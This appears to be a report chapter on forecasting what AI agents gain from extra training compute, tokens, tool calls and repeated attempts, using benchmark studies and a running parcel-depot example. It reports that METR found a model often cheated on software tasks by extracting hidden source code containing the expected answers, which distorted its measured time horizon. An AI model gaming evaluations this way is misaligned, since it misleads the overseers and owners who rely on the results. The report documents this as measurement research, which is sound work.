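More recent results suggest that no single type of curve is always best. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter model twice, once on math problems and once on the same problems plus 5,000 coding problems. They used the first 200 training steps to fit a saturating curve and a straight line against the logarithm of compute, then continued training to step 350, which took nearly twice the compute. The two fits were often nearly indistinguishable up to step 200. After that, the model trained only on math followed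 the straight line more closely, while the other model leveled off, so the straight line increasingly overestimated its results.

Cheng and colleagues offer an explanation for the similarity, based on a simplified mathematical model in which training gradually makes an agent more likely to pick a valid strategy for a problem. They prove that both curves approximate this process over a limited range, with an error bound that grows with the square of that range. Either curve should therefore fit a short stretch of training well, so a good fit is little evidence of which one will hold later.

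### A test at 100 times the compute

Zheng and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested forecasts much further beyond the fitted range. They trained agents on StarPilot and on Craftax, a game in which the agent fights enemies and descends through a series of levels. Both games are single-player, so they had all agents play the same 1,024 reserved versions of the game and counted the agent with the higher reward on each version as the winner. They calculated Elo ratings from these results, setting a randomly acting agent's rating to zero.

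In the first stage, they found the best training settings at small budgets and extrapolated them to larger ones. At each small budget, they tried seven learning rates and seven batch sizes with four model sizes. Settings extrapolated from budgets up to 10¹⁶ FLOP worked almost as well at 10¹⁷ FLOP as the best settings found by searching at that budget. In StarPilot, the average reward was 32.0 with the extrapolated settings and 32.3 with the searched ones. In Craftax, it was 63.5 and 64.8, respectively.

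In the second stage, they used the extrapolated settings to find the best model size at each budget from 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷ FLOP. The predicted best size for 10¹⁸ FLOP was 31% too large in StarPilot and 3% too large in Craftax. Neither error mattered much, because agents of the predicted sizes were only 8 Elo points below the best ones in StarPilot and 25 points below in Craftax.

The best agents' ratings rose by about 241 points for each tenfold increase in compute in StarPilot and 224 in Craftax. Zheng and colleagues extended these trends to 10 and 100 times the largest compute budget used in the fit.

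| Game | Training compute | Predicted Elo | Measured Elo | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarPilot | 10¹⁸ FLOP | 1,151.5 | 1,110.7 | +41 |
| StarPilot | 10¹⁹ FLOP | 1,392.5 | 1,312.3 | +80 |
| Craftax | 10¹⁸ FLOP | 2,043.0 | 2,087.5 | −45 |
| Craftax | 10¹⁹ FLOP | 2,266.8 | 2,185.9 | +81 |

An error of 81 points means an agent with the predicted rating would score about 61% against the actual agent, instead of 50%. Zheng and colleagues therefore report errors in expected score of about 6 percentage points at 10 times the compute and 11 at 100 times. Similar lines for average reward did much worse. The StarPilot line fitted the small runs well but extrapolated poorly, and the Craftax line didn't fit the small runs.

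For someone deciding whether to pay for more compute, the error in the predicted gain matters more than the error in the predicted rating. Going from 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ FLOP was forecast to add 482 points in StarPilot and 448 in Craftax. Measured from the fitted lines at 10¹⁷, the actual gains were about 402 and 367, so both forecasts were about a fifth too high. The error was larger for the last tenfold increase in Craftax. The agent with the predicted model size already had a rating of 2,063 at 10¹⁸ FLOP, and going to 10¹⁹ added only 123 points, a little over half of the expected 224. This is a single step in one game, but it is the step that an owner of the smaller agent would have been deciding whether to pay for.

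The largest Craftax agent scored 54.0% on the benchmark, compared with 20.6% for the best previously published result, but it trained on 135 billion observations and the earlier agent on 4 billion. The straight line forecast only the Elo rating, not this percentage. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that such ratings compare agents only with each other and have no direct meaning for the task. Suppose one parcel agent sorts 20 parcels correctly on every test day and another sorts 21. The second wins every comparison, as it would if it sorted 100. An owner who is paid per parcel therefore needs another mapping, from ratings to parcels, just as predicting reward from intrinsic performance requires a mapping from compute to reward.

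The Craftax results also showed that a smooth overall trend can hide irregular stretches. A larger model did better than a smaller one at 10¹⁴ FLOP, worse at 3 × 10¹⁴, and better again at 10¹⁵. Zheng and colleagues suspect that the cause is the game's first level, where fighting enemies is easy to learn and brings rewards but isn't needed to reach the dungeon on the next level. Once the agents learned to enter the dungeon, they stopped fighting. Replacing one skill with another required no extra capacity, so the smaller model benefited from seeing more observations for the same compute. Zheng and colleagues conclude that a single law may not hold for every environment. They also tested only one learning algorithm.

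### Fixing the score and predicting the resources

A developer can avoid extrapolating reward by choosing a target score and predicting what it will take to reach it. Rybkin, Nauman and colleagues (2025), in *Value-Based Deep RL Scales Predictably*, do this for agents that learn to estimate the future reward of each action. Such an agent can learn from the same experience repeatedly, so it can partly replace data with compute. The number of updates it makes for each new piece of data is the update ratio σ. The data needed to reach a chosen score is approximately

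D(σ) = D_min + (k/σ)^p

where *k* and *p* are fitted constants and D_min is the amount of data that the agent needs however often it reuses it. The compute is proportional to the model size, the batch size, σ and D(σ).

Suppose the parcel agent, with a fixed model and batch size, needs 100 + 400/σ thousand parcels to reach its target. We can count compute in units of one update per thousand parcels.

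| Update ratio σ | Parcels (thousands) | Compute | Cost if data is cheap | Cost if data is expensive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 500 | 1,000 | 2,500 |
| 2 | 300 | 600 | 900 | 1,800 |
| 4 | 200 | 800 | 1,000 | 1,600 |
| 8 | 150 | 1,200 | 1,350 | 1,800 |

The agent should make two updates for each piece of data when a thousand parcels cost as much as one unit of compute (fourth column), and four when they cost four times as much (last column). The same method can therefore be used to value upgrades other than processors, such as a second depot that supplies more data.

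Rybkin and colleagues report that their formulas predict the data and compute needed at update ratios higher than those used to fit them. They also find that the best update ratio changes predictably with the total budget, so they can use small runs to choose settings for a large one. They tested three learning algorithms, mostly on simulated robots and similar control tasks, and kept model size constant. *Compute-Optimal Scaling for Value-Based Deep RL* (2025) adds model size as a second way to use more compute. Raising the update ratio makes training take longer without using much more memory, so the choice between raising it and enlarging the model depends partly on whether the developer is short of time or memory.

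### Checking a forecast

The most direct check is a larger run that was not used to fit the curve. It has to be large enough that the candidate curves predict clearly different results. In the parcel example, the power law and the saturating curve with a ceiling of 0.6 differ by only 0.007 at twice the largest budget. The developer would need more than 20,000 test parcels to make that difference twice the sampling error. At ten times the largest budget, the difference is 0.055, and a few hundred parcels would be enough. The developer should also choose the candidate curves before seeing the result, since it is easy to find a formula afterwards that fits every point.

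Two training runs with the same settings can end with different scores, because training involves random choices. Extrapolation magnifies these differences. If a developer fits a straight line to ratings at 10¹⁵, 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁷ FLOP, each with a standard error of 20 points, the forecast has a standard error of about 31 points at 10¹⁸ FLOP and 44 at 10¹⁹, even if the true relation is a straight line. Averaging five runs at each budget instead of using one would reduce these errors by more than half. Zheng and colleagues used ten runs for each configuration in their second stage and averaged the middle half of the results to limit the influence of unusually good or bad runs.

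Repeated runs also let the developer give a range instead of a single number. Khatri and colleagues trained three models with identical settings, found that the fitted ceilings varied by up to 0.015 in either direction, and treated 0.02 as their margin of error. The developer can also draw runs at random from those available, with repeats allowed, fit the curve again, and do this many times. The spread of the forecasts shows how much they depend on chance, but not whether the formula is wrong, so the developer should also try other formulas and refit without the earliest runs. For the parcel agent, the three curves alone give a range from 0.59 to 0.76 at 100 times the compute.

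Settings that suit a small run may be poor for a large one. If the developer doesn't retune them, the larger agents will do worse than they could, and the curve will seem to flatten too early. Neumann and Gros mostly used default settings and warn that tuning could change their exponents. Hilton and colleagues adjusted the learning rate to model size, but saved money by taking intermediate results from long runs instead of training separately for each budget. A learning rate planned for a long run may not suit a shorter one, so they regard their exponents as uncertain.

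Tuning for the forecast can take a lot of compute. At 10¹⁷ FLOP per run, Zheng and colleagues tested 196 combinations of settings and model size, with five runs each. That took about 10²⁰ FLOP in total, as much as ten training runs at 10¹⁹ FLOP. A developer deciding on only one larger run would have to test far fewer combinations, or stop at smaller budgets and accept a less certain forecast.

Finally, the developer has to test the agent on the kind of task it will do. Khatri and colleagues made forecasts for problems from the same collection as the training problems. Cheng and colleagues also tested their models on other subjects, and found that forecasts were reliable for math but less so for coding and planning.

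The time between an action and its reward also affects how much training an agent needs. In an experiment with handwritten digits, Hilton and colleagues varied how many steps of later rewards the learning algorithm credited to each action. The number of interactions needed for 99% accuracy was roughly a fixed amount plus an amount proportional to that number of steps. If the parcel agent learned from rewards that arrived within minutes, its curve would probably underestimate the training it needs for decisions whose results arrive weeks later.

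## Forecasting what language-model agents gain from more resources

A language-model agent works in a loop. The model reads the task and the record of previous steps, writes some reasoning and a command, receives the result, and continues until it submits an answer or reaches a limit. The developer can let this loop run longer, add tools, or start several copies without retraining the model. In 2025 and 2026, researchers measured how much these extra resources help on many kinds of tasks.

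### Tokens

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, gave agents up to 50 million tokens per attempt at a set of cybersecurity tasks. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that the success rate rose roughly with the logarithm of the token budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. For about 8% of the tasks, agents succeeded only after the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

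If each doubling of tokens raises an agent's success rate by the same number of percentage points, further gains soon require many more tokens. In an example from AISI, a model succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million, a gain of about 5.4 points per doubling. At that rate, it would reach about 35% with 100 million tokens but would need about 2.4 billion to reach 60%.

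The gain also depends heavily on the task. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested six models released between May 2025 and March 2026 on five benchmarks. They raised the token limit above the level that published tests typically use and let the agents submit any number of answers. The last column of the table shows the average gain per tenfold increase in the limit.

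| Benchmark | Typical limit | Raised limit | Average gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced math) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
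| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

Models seem to gain little on both TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro, but for different reasons. The TerminalBench limit rose by only 37%, and all six models were still improving when they reached it. On SWE-Bench Pro, the limit almost doubled, and most of the curves had nearly flattened. The gains on FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam varied so much between models that an average would be a poor forecast for any one model.

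One reason for flat curves is that agents stop producing new answers before they run out of tokens, so a larger token budget doesn't help an agent that has settled on a wrong answer. McFadyen and colleagues stopped a run when the agent had given essentially the same answer three times in a row. When agents received no feedback, this rule ended more than 90% of the runs on every benchmark except TerminalBench, where about a third of the runs used up the budget.

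A curve for one model can also mislead a developer about the next model. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models usually gained more from large budgets, mainly because they could solve harder tasks and solved them more reliably. AISI's *More compute, more capability* expresses this as a time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for a task that the model has a given probability of completing. At an 80% chance of success, the best models' horizon on AISI's cybersecurity tasks was about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million, so each doubling of the budget made it about 1.6 times longer. The 14-hour figure is partly an extrapolation, because the longest task in the suite, as AISI described it in May 2026, took 12 hours.

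On some tasks, the success rate stays at zero until the budget passes a threshold. A human expert would need about 20 hours to successfully attack one of AISI's simulated networks, and no model completed the attack with fewer than 30 million tokens. Below such a threshold, partial progress is more informative than the success rate, and AISI also counts how many of the attack's 32 steps each agent completes.

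To find the effect of the limit, a developer has to set it in advance and vary it. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* instead compares four runs of the same agent on each of 500 programming problems. Success rose slightly from the cheapest run to the second cheapest and then leveled off. In the expensive runs, agents viewed and edited the same files over and over. But a run may become expensive because it is going badly, so these results don't show that a lower limit would have been harmless.

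### Tools and feedback

An agent may not benefit from a larger allowance of tool calls if it doesn't know about the increase. *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (2025) studies agents that search the web with a limited number of tool calls. Raising the limit alone did not improve their results. The agents used larger limits more effectively when a simple add-on kept showing them how much of their budget was left. A test may therefore show no benefit from an upgrade because the agent wasn't told about it.

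Feedback can matter more than tokens or tool calls. McFadyen and colleagues ran every task in two versions. In one, the agent was told only that its answer had been saved, and in the other, it learned whether the answer was correct and could continue if it wasn't. On Humanity's Last Exam, letting the agent submit further answers added 9.3 points without this feedback and 25.2 points with it. On SWE-Bench Pro, it added 12.7 points without feedback and 16.0 with it. Feedback had no significant effect on the final success rate in the other three benchmarks.

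An agent at work rarely has someone to tell it whether its answer is right. A programming agent can run tests, and a math agent can have a computer check a formal proof, but an agent giving medical advice may never find out whether it was right. A performance curve measured with perfect feedback will therefore overestimate how much such an agent gains from more tokens.

### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

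A developer can also start several copies of the agent on the same task. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, it fails with probability 1 − *p*. If the attempts are independent, all *k* of them fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Suppose an agent has a 0.3 chance of fixing a fault in the parcel depot's software each time it tries. Five independent attempts have a 1 − 0.7⁵ = 0.83 chance of producing at least one correct repair, and ten have a 0.97 chance.

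In practice, an agent's attempts at the same task tend to fail together, because copies of the agent share the same gaps in knowledge. Suppose the agent can't fix half of all faults, and each attempt at one of the others succeeds with probability 0.6. Its average success rate is 0.3 per attempt, but it will never fix more than half of the faults, however many attempts it makes.

The formula also assumes that someone can recognize the correct repair. Suppose the agent has a 0.3 chance on every fault, but the depot's tests accept 90% of correct repairs and 20% of wrong ones, and the depot installs the first repair that passes. Each attempt then has a 0.27 chance of producing a correct repair that passes and a 0.14 chance of a wrong one that passes. However many copies the developer starts, at most 0.27 / 0.41, or about 66%, of faults get a correct repair.

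| Attempts | Independent, perfect check | Half the faults unfixable, perfect check | Independent, unreliable check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.43 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 0.495 | 0.61 |
| 10 | 0.97 | 0.50 | 0.66 |

With no check at all, the depot has to choose a repair at random, and its chance stays at 0.3.

A developer can detect correlated failures with only two attempts per task, by counting how often both succeed. The average success rate isn't enough, because it can be the same whether or not failures are correlated. For example, an agent might fix 30% of faults on average. If every fault is equally hard and the attempts are independent, both attempts will succeed on 9% of faults. If half the faults are unfixable and each attempt has a 60% chance of fixing any of the others, both will succeed on 18%.

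McFadyen and colleagues count a run as successful if any of its answers is correct, which in effect assumes that a correct answer can always be identified. When they counted only the first or the last answer from the runs without feedback, success rates fell on most benchmarks. They fell most on HealthBench, where models often found a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. In a small pilot, having another language model choose among the answers recovered much of the loss on some benchmarks.

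### One long run or ten short ones

With a fixed token budget, more attempts usually mean fewer tokens for each. McFadyen and colleagues used their recorded runs to compare how often one full-length run succeeded with how often at least one of ten runs succeeded within a tenth of the tokens. For HealthBench, which has no right or wrong answers, they counted a score above the median as a success.

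| Benchmark | Total tokens | One long run | Ten short runs | Budget at which ten short runs become better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 10 million | 0.501 | 0.784 | about 23,000 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 5 million | 0.417 | 0.606 | about 219,000 |
| TerminalBench | 10 million | 0.657 | 0.720 | 5–10 million |
| FrontierMath | 10 million | 0.625 | 0.653 | 9–10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 30 million | 0.673 | 0.701 | 23–30 million |

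On the first two benchmarks, an agent only has to write an answer, so a short run is enough for a serious attempt. On the other three, it has to explore files or run programs first, and ten copies with too few tokens each may all stop before reaching a solution. Extra copies helped on these three only near the largest budgets.

The advantage of short runs was generally smaller for newer models. On FrontierMath, three of the six models did worse with ten short runs than with one long run, even at the full budget. But McFadyen and colleagues used only 12 FrontierMath problems, so the average difference of 0.028 amounts to a third of one problem.

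Time can still be a reason to prefer short runs. Ten copies working in parallel finish in about a tenth of the time of one long run. If the depot needs a repair within the hour, the developer may have to accept a lower chance of success per token.

### Money and time on the Erdős problems

The cost of an attempt varies widely between tasks. AISI's 50-million-token cybersecurity runs cost about $10 on average and at most $60. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom allowed an agent $300 and 72 hours for each of 68 mathematical conjectures that nobody had settled by August 2026. Paul Erdős posed most of them, and Bloom, who maintains a website of Erdős's problems, chose the ones he thought most difficult and interesting. The agent had to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language for proofs that a computer can check, so the check on answers was close to perfect.

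Adamczewski and Bloom gave five models one attempt each at the 68 conjectures. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra settled two, numbers 74 and 126, and the other four models settled none. At $300 per attempt, 68 attempts cost about $20,000, or about $10,000 per conjecture settled.

The researchers also got a result for a larger budget because of an accounting error. OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, so the researchers used an earlier model's prices, which were about half as high. The failed attempts actually cost $545 to $572 each. In the same run, Astra also disproved conjecture 1 for $405, but the researchers left this solution out of the score because it cost more than $300. Nearly doubling the budget therefore raised the number of solutions from two to three. The comparison is imperfect because the agent could see its remaining budget and paced its work accordingly.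 When it had actually spent $300, the display still showed about $140 left.

The researchers then made further attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and various agent setups. Epoch AI, the research organization that ran the tests, reports in *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) that Astra solved five of the 68 problems across all attempts, at a total cost of over $220,000, or about $44,000 per solved problem.

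| Problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each solution | Working time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 | 27 and 84 hours |
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 | 5 to 19 hours |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 | 8 to 17 hours |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 | 20 hours |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 | 41 hours |

Astra made between two and five attempts at each of another 56 problems, 172 attempts in total, and solved none of them. The results of repeated attempts at the same problem are far from independent. Across the 61 problems with more than one attempt, Astra succeeded in 14 of 192 attempts, or 7.3%. If each attempt had this chance of success independently, the formula for repeated attempts predicts that Astra would have solved about 13 different problems. It solved five, and ten of its 14 successes came from the same two problems.

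Problems 548 and 571 took a second or third attempt to solve. Three failed attempts on a problem are weak evidence that an agent can't solve it, since an agent with a one-in-three chance of success on each attempt fails three times in a row about 30% of the time. The attempts also differed in budget and setup, so it's unclear how much of the improvement came from repetition and how much from longer runs. Adamczewski and Bloom recommend a systematic study that varies the number of attempts and the length of runs separately.

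The costs of the solutions give some idea of how to divide a budget. Every solution to problem 126 cost more than $150 and less than $250, so a single $300 attempt would have succeeded each time, while two $150 attempts would have failed. Half of the solutions to problem 74 cost $150 or less, so two $150 attempts would have had a 75% chance of at least one success, compared with six successes out of six for a single $300 attempt. These estimates assume that the agent would have worked the same way if it had seen a smaller budget.

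Irregular, a company that worked with AISI on the cybersecurity tests, proposes measuring cost per success, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. On problem 126, a limit of $200 would have stopped two of the four attempts before they finished, and the cost per success would have been $374. With a limit of $250, all four would have finished, and it would have been $211. On AISI and Irregular's own difficult tasks, cost per success also fell as the limit increased, then rose at higher limits. They had expected the rise because extra money eventually goes mostly to runs that have already made a fatal mistake or face a problem the model can't solve.

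More working time would not have helped without more money. Astra's successful attempts typically cost around $15 per hour, so an attempt used up $300 in about 20 hours, well before the 72-hour limit. If the owner could have spent $1,500, time would have been the scarcer resource, since the most expensive solution took 84 hours.

The value of additional helpers and reference material is also uncertain. The Erdős agent could delegate work to other copies of the model and consult 476,000 mathematics papers. Adamczewski and Bloom included both in case future models could use them, although neither had improved accuracy in OEIS Open, an earlier test on open conjectures.

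The results were soon out of date as a guide to what AI could solve. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the benchmark's results page, people and AI systems had together solved 17 of the 68 problems by October 29, 2026. Many of these solutions came from a collection of over 700 proofs that OpenAI released that month. Astra's 172 failures are therefore evidence about Astra within a particular range of budgets, and a forecaster can't apply them to another model.

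### How the test setup changes the curve

A harness is the program that passes observations to the model, carries out its commands and controls what the model can remember. Changing the harness can change the whole resource curve. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions. The score depends on how few actions an agent needs compared with people. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives Astra's results at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks. In the Standard harness, the model could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep. The Provider Adapter harness also preserved the model's reasoning between requests and condensed long conversations.

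| Reasoning effort | Standard harness: score | Cost | Provider Adapter: score | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | $49,791 | 96.7% | $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5% | $38,166 | 98.0% | $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

In the Standard harness, raising reasoning effort from none to the maximum added 27.5 points to the score. In the Provider Adapter harness, it added only 1.9, because the score was already near its limit. A developer who used the first gain to forecast the second would have overestimated it by more than a factor of ten. The total cost also fell as reasoning effort rose from medium to maximum, possibly because an agent that thinks harder about each move needs fewer moves. Reasoning effort is therefore a poor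 measure of the resources an agent uses.

The earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol showed a similar effect. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after each action and deleted the oldest messages when the record grew too long. Preserving the reasoning and summarizing old messages raised the score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote a sixth as many tokens. OpenAI has a commercial interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's own results for Astra are consistent with this finding. These agents gained more from better use of memory than from additional thinking.

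The rules for scoring can matter just as much. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks, this time for a 50% chance of success. The model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR calculated the horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
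|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | not given |

The highest estimate is more than 20 times the lowest, although all three describe the same model on the same tasks. METR considers none of them a robust measurement. Excluding attempts that involved cheating removed all the data for several informative long tasks, which partly explains the large uncertainty. An owner who wants working software should count cheating as failure, since an answer copied from a test would be useless in the depot. Even then, the estimate depends on how much of the cheating METR detected.

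### Can the agent predict its own success?

Before using any resources on a task, an agent could estimate its chance of success. *Blind Spots* (2026) tests this with command-line tasks. Each model read only a task's description and estimated its probability of solving the task. All the models were overconfident. On one benchmark, the average estimate exceeded the actual success rate by 13 percentage points for GLM-5.2, the best-calibrated model, and by 38 for Qwen3.5-9B, a much smaller one. On a harder benchmark, the models' estimates fell by less than their success rates, so the gaps grew to 15 and 41 points.

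*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* examines whether estimates of an agent's chance of success improve once it has started work, using 100 programming tasks and three models. For each task, a second agent based on the same model estimated the first agent's chance of success at several points. Before the work began, the second agent could read the code but couldn't run it. During the work, it saw the steps taken so far. Afterwards, it saw the finished solution.

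The agents became less confident as they worked, but their confidence fell by almost the same amount in successful and failed attempts. Claude Opus 4.5's average estimate of its chance of success was 58% a quarter of the way through and 17% at three quarters, while its success rate was 27%. It went from overconfident to underconfident without getting better at predicting which attempts would succeed. GPT-5.2-Codex and Gemini 3 Pro also became less confident but remained overconfident.

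When deciding which tasks should get more resources, the order of the estimates matters more than their average. One measure of how well the estimates rank tasks is the chance that a randomly chosen success received a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure, where guessing gives 0.5. The three models scored 0.62, 0.64 and 0.53 before the work, and 0.58, 0.55 and 0.51 after seeing the finished solution. With 100 tasks, the individual differences are too small to be statistically significant, but seeing the solution did not improve any model's score. Plausible-looking solutions may have raised the models' estimates when those estimates should have reflected how hard the tasks were.

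Asking the second agent to look for bugs reduced its overconfidence by up to 15 points, but for GPT-5.2-Codex this lowered the estimates for good and bad solutions about equally. A simple statistical correction of the original estimates reduced the average gap between stated confidence and actual success much further, to 0.01. This correction doesn't change the order of the estimates, so it helps an owner predict how many tasks will succeed but not which ones.

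Training might produce better forecasts. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) has the agent state a number with every action, which should equal the probability that the whole run will succeed, given everything so far:

cₜ ≈ P(Y = 1 | hₜ)

Here hₜ is the history at step *t*, and *Y* is 1 if the agent eventually solves the task and 0 if it doesn't. The target is eventual success because an agent can reach a solution by many routes, which makes it hard to define a correct step. The evaluation is also meant to separate foresight from reliance on simpler clues, since an agent could appear to predict failure well just by noticing that a task is hard or that a run has already lasted a long time.

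Predictions of cost have similar weaknesses. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, the correlation between models' predicted and actual token use was at most 0.39. Models predicted their output tokens more accurately than their input tokens, which make up most of the cost. Even a perfect forecast of the average cost would often be far off for a single run, because the most expensive of four runs on the same problem typically cost about twice as much as the cheapest.

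### Predicting success with a larger budget

None of these experiments collected the forecast needed to decide on an upgrade. An agent deciding whether to request more tokens needs to know its chance of success with both its present budget and the larger one. The self-assessment studies covered only runs with unchanged resources. *TokenCast* (2026), which forecasts token use at the start of a task and during the work, also tells the forecaster to assume the agent's existing limits. *BAGEN* came closer by asking how much more budget an agent would need, but an estimate of the amount needed to finish doesn't give the chance of success at any particular budget.

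An agent that is well calibrated at its present budget may still misjudge how much it would gain from a larger one. Suppose an agent estimates its chance of success at 0.7 now and 0.8 with twice the tokens, while the true chances are 0.3 and 0.6. It is overconfident in both cases, yet it underestimates the gain, predicting 0.1 when the true gain is 0.3. Subtracting 0.4 from both estimates would correct the first but leave the predicted gain at 0.1.

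Extreme overconfidence also makes the forecast useless. Before starting the programming tasks, Gemini 3 Pro estimated its chance of success at 99% on average, but it succeeded only 22% of the time. It could therefore predict an average gain of at most one percentage point from any amount of extra resources. An agent with such estimates would have little reason to ask for help, even with tasks it was about to fail.

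Forecasting from outside is also at an early stage. AISI is developing methods to predict performance at high budgets from low-budget runs, but lists whether this is possible as an open question. Fitting a curve to those runs raises the same difficulties as forecasting from small training runs.

Researchers could test an agent's forecast of what it gains from more tokens with data like those of McFadyen and colleagues, who recorded how many tokens each run had used when it first reached a correct answer. With such data, a 10-million-token run also shows whether the agent had succeeded by 1 million or 3 million tokens. Before each run, researchers could ask the agent to estimate its chance of success at each of the three budgets, then compare the predicted gains with the measured ones. An agent that can see its budget may pace itself differently, so researchers would need to run it separately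 at each limit.

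## Deciding whether more resources are worth their cost

Anyone who forecasts the gain from more resources still has to compare it with their price. Around 1990, the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald worked out how a program can make this comparison for its own calculations. Under their rule, an agent should continue calculating as long as the expected benefit of the next calculation exceeds the value of the time or money it uses. The rule also applies to buying a processor, since a processor's benefit comes from the calculations it makes possible.

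### The value of computation

More thinking helps an agent only if it might change what the agent does. The value of a computation is therefore

expected value of the agent's choice after the computation − expected value of its choice now − cost

Suppose the parcel agent can send a van by the main road, which is worth 0.6, or by a side road, which is worth 0.8 if it is clear and 0.2 if it is blocked. If both are equally likely, the side road is worth 0.5 on average, so the agent would choose the main road. If it first calculates whether the side road is clear, it will get 0.8 half the time and 0.6 otherwise, for an average of 0.7. The calculation is therefore worth 0.1 before subtracting its cost. If the side road were worth at most 0.55 even when clear, the calculation would be worth nothing, because the agent would choose the main road whatever it learned.

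To estimate this value in advance, the agent only needs to know how likely each result is. It can learn this from records of similar calculations, such as a performance profile.

An agent that looks only one calculation ahead can stop too soon. On busy mornings, the parcel planner's quality was 0.40 after one second, 0.50 after two and 0.80 after four. If each second of planning lowers utility by 0.12, continuing from one second to two isn't worthwhile, because quality rises by only 0.10, but continuing from one second to four is, because quality rises by 0.40 and the extra time takes away only 0.36. An agent should therefore compare several stopping points, not just the next one.

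Estimating the value of a calculation also takes computation, so the estimate has to use much less of it than the calculation does. The small predictor that Zhao and colleagues trained meets this condition.

### A worked decision

Suppose the parcel agent's daily utility is

U(C) = 1 − 0.6 × C^(−0.3)

where *C* is the amount of computing power it rents, and *C* = 1 today. Each extra unit costs 0.05 per day, in the same units as utility.

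| Computing power | Utility | Gain over today | Extra cost | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.400 | – | – | – |
| 2 | 0.513 | 0.113 | 0.050 | 0.063 |
| 2.7 | 0.555 | 0.155 | 0.085 | 0.070 |
| 4 | 0.604 | 0.204 | 0.150 | 0.054 |
| 8 | 0.678 | 0.278 | 0.350 | −0.072 |

The first doubling, from one unit to two, adds 0.113 to utility and costs 0.05. The second adds 0.091 but costs 0.10, because it takes two more units. The best amount of computing power is where a small increase adds as much utility as it costs. The slope of the utility curve is 0.18 × *C*^(−1.3), and setting this equal to 0.05 gives *C* ≈ 2.7. An owner who only checked whether the total gain exceeded the total cost might rent four units, which is better than renting one but worse than renting two.

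The best amount is about 2.1 units if the exponent is 0.2 instead of 0.3, and about 3.1 if it is 0.4. But net gain changes slowly near its maximum, so an agent that rents 2.7 units in either case loses less than 0.005 per day compared with the best choice. A rough forecast is therefore often good enough when an agent can buy any amount.

The forecast matters much more when the agent can't choose the amount. Suppose the only offer is a contract for four units at an extra 0.20 per day. Before subtracting that 0.20, the contract adds 0.145 to daily utility if the exponent is 0.2, and 0.255 if it is 0.4. The agent therefore loses about 0.055 per day in the first case and gains about 0.055 in the second.

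### When to pay for a trial

If the agent considers these two exponents equally likely, its expected net gain from signing the contract is almost zero. A trial that revealed the exponent would let it sign only when the exponent is 0.4. It would gain 0.055 units of utility per day half the time, so the trial is worth about 0.027 per day of the contract. For a 100-day contract, the agent should give up to 2.7 units of utility for the trial, which is nearly seven days of its present utility.

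A trial has value only if its result could change the decision. The agent should sign at a price of 0.10 per day and refuse at 0.30, whichever exponent is right, so a trial would have no value at either price. At 0.16, a trial would be worth only about 0.007 per day, because signing without one is already a good bet.

A real trial can also give the wrong answer. The agent might rent a second unit for nine days and see whether its average utility is closer to 0.478, which an exponent of 0.2 predicts, or to 0.545, which 0.4 predicts. If daily results vary with a standard deviation of 0.1, the agent will choose the wrong exponent about 16% of the time. These errors reduce the trial's value from 0.027 to about 0.019 per day.

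A small trial can also miss a large benefit. No model completed AISI's simulated network attack with fewer than 30 million tokens, so a developer who raised the budget from 5 million to 10 million would have seen no successes. The trial has to include budgets large enough to inform the decision.

### Gains that compound

In these examples, an upgrade improves the agent's results but doesn't make the next upgrade any easier. An agent that earns money, writes software or does research may be able to use its gains to obtain more resources. A simple model of this has two equations:

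dI/dt = I^α × C^(1−α)

dC/dt = I^c

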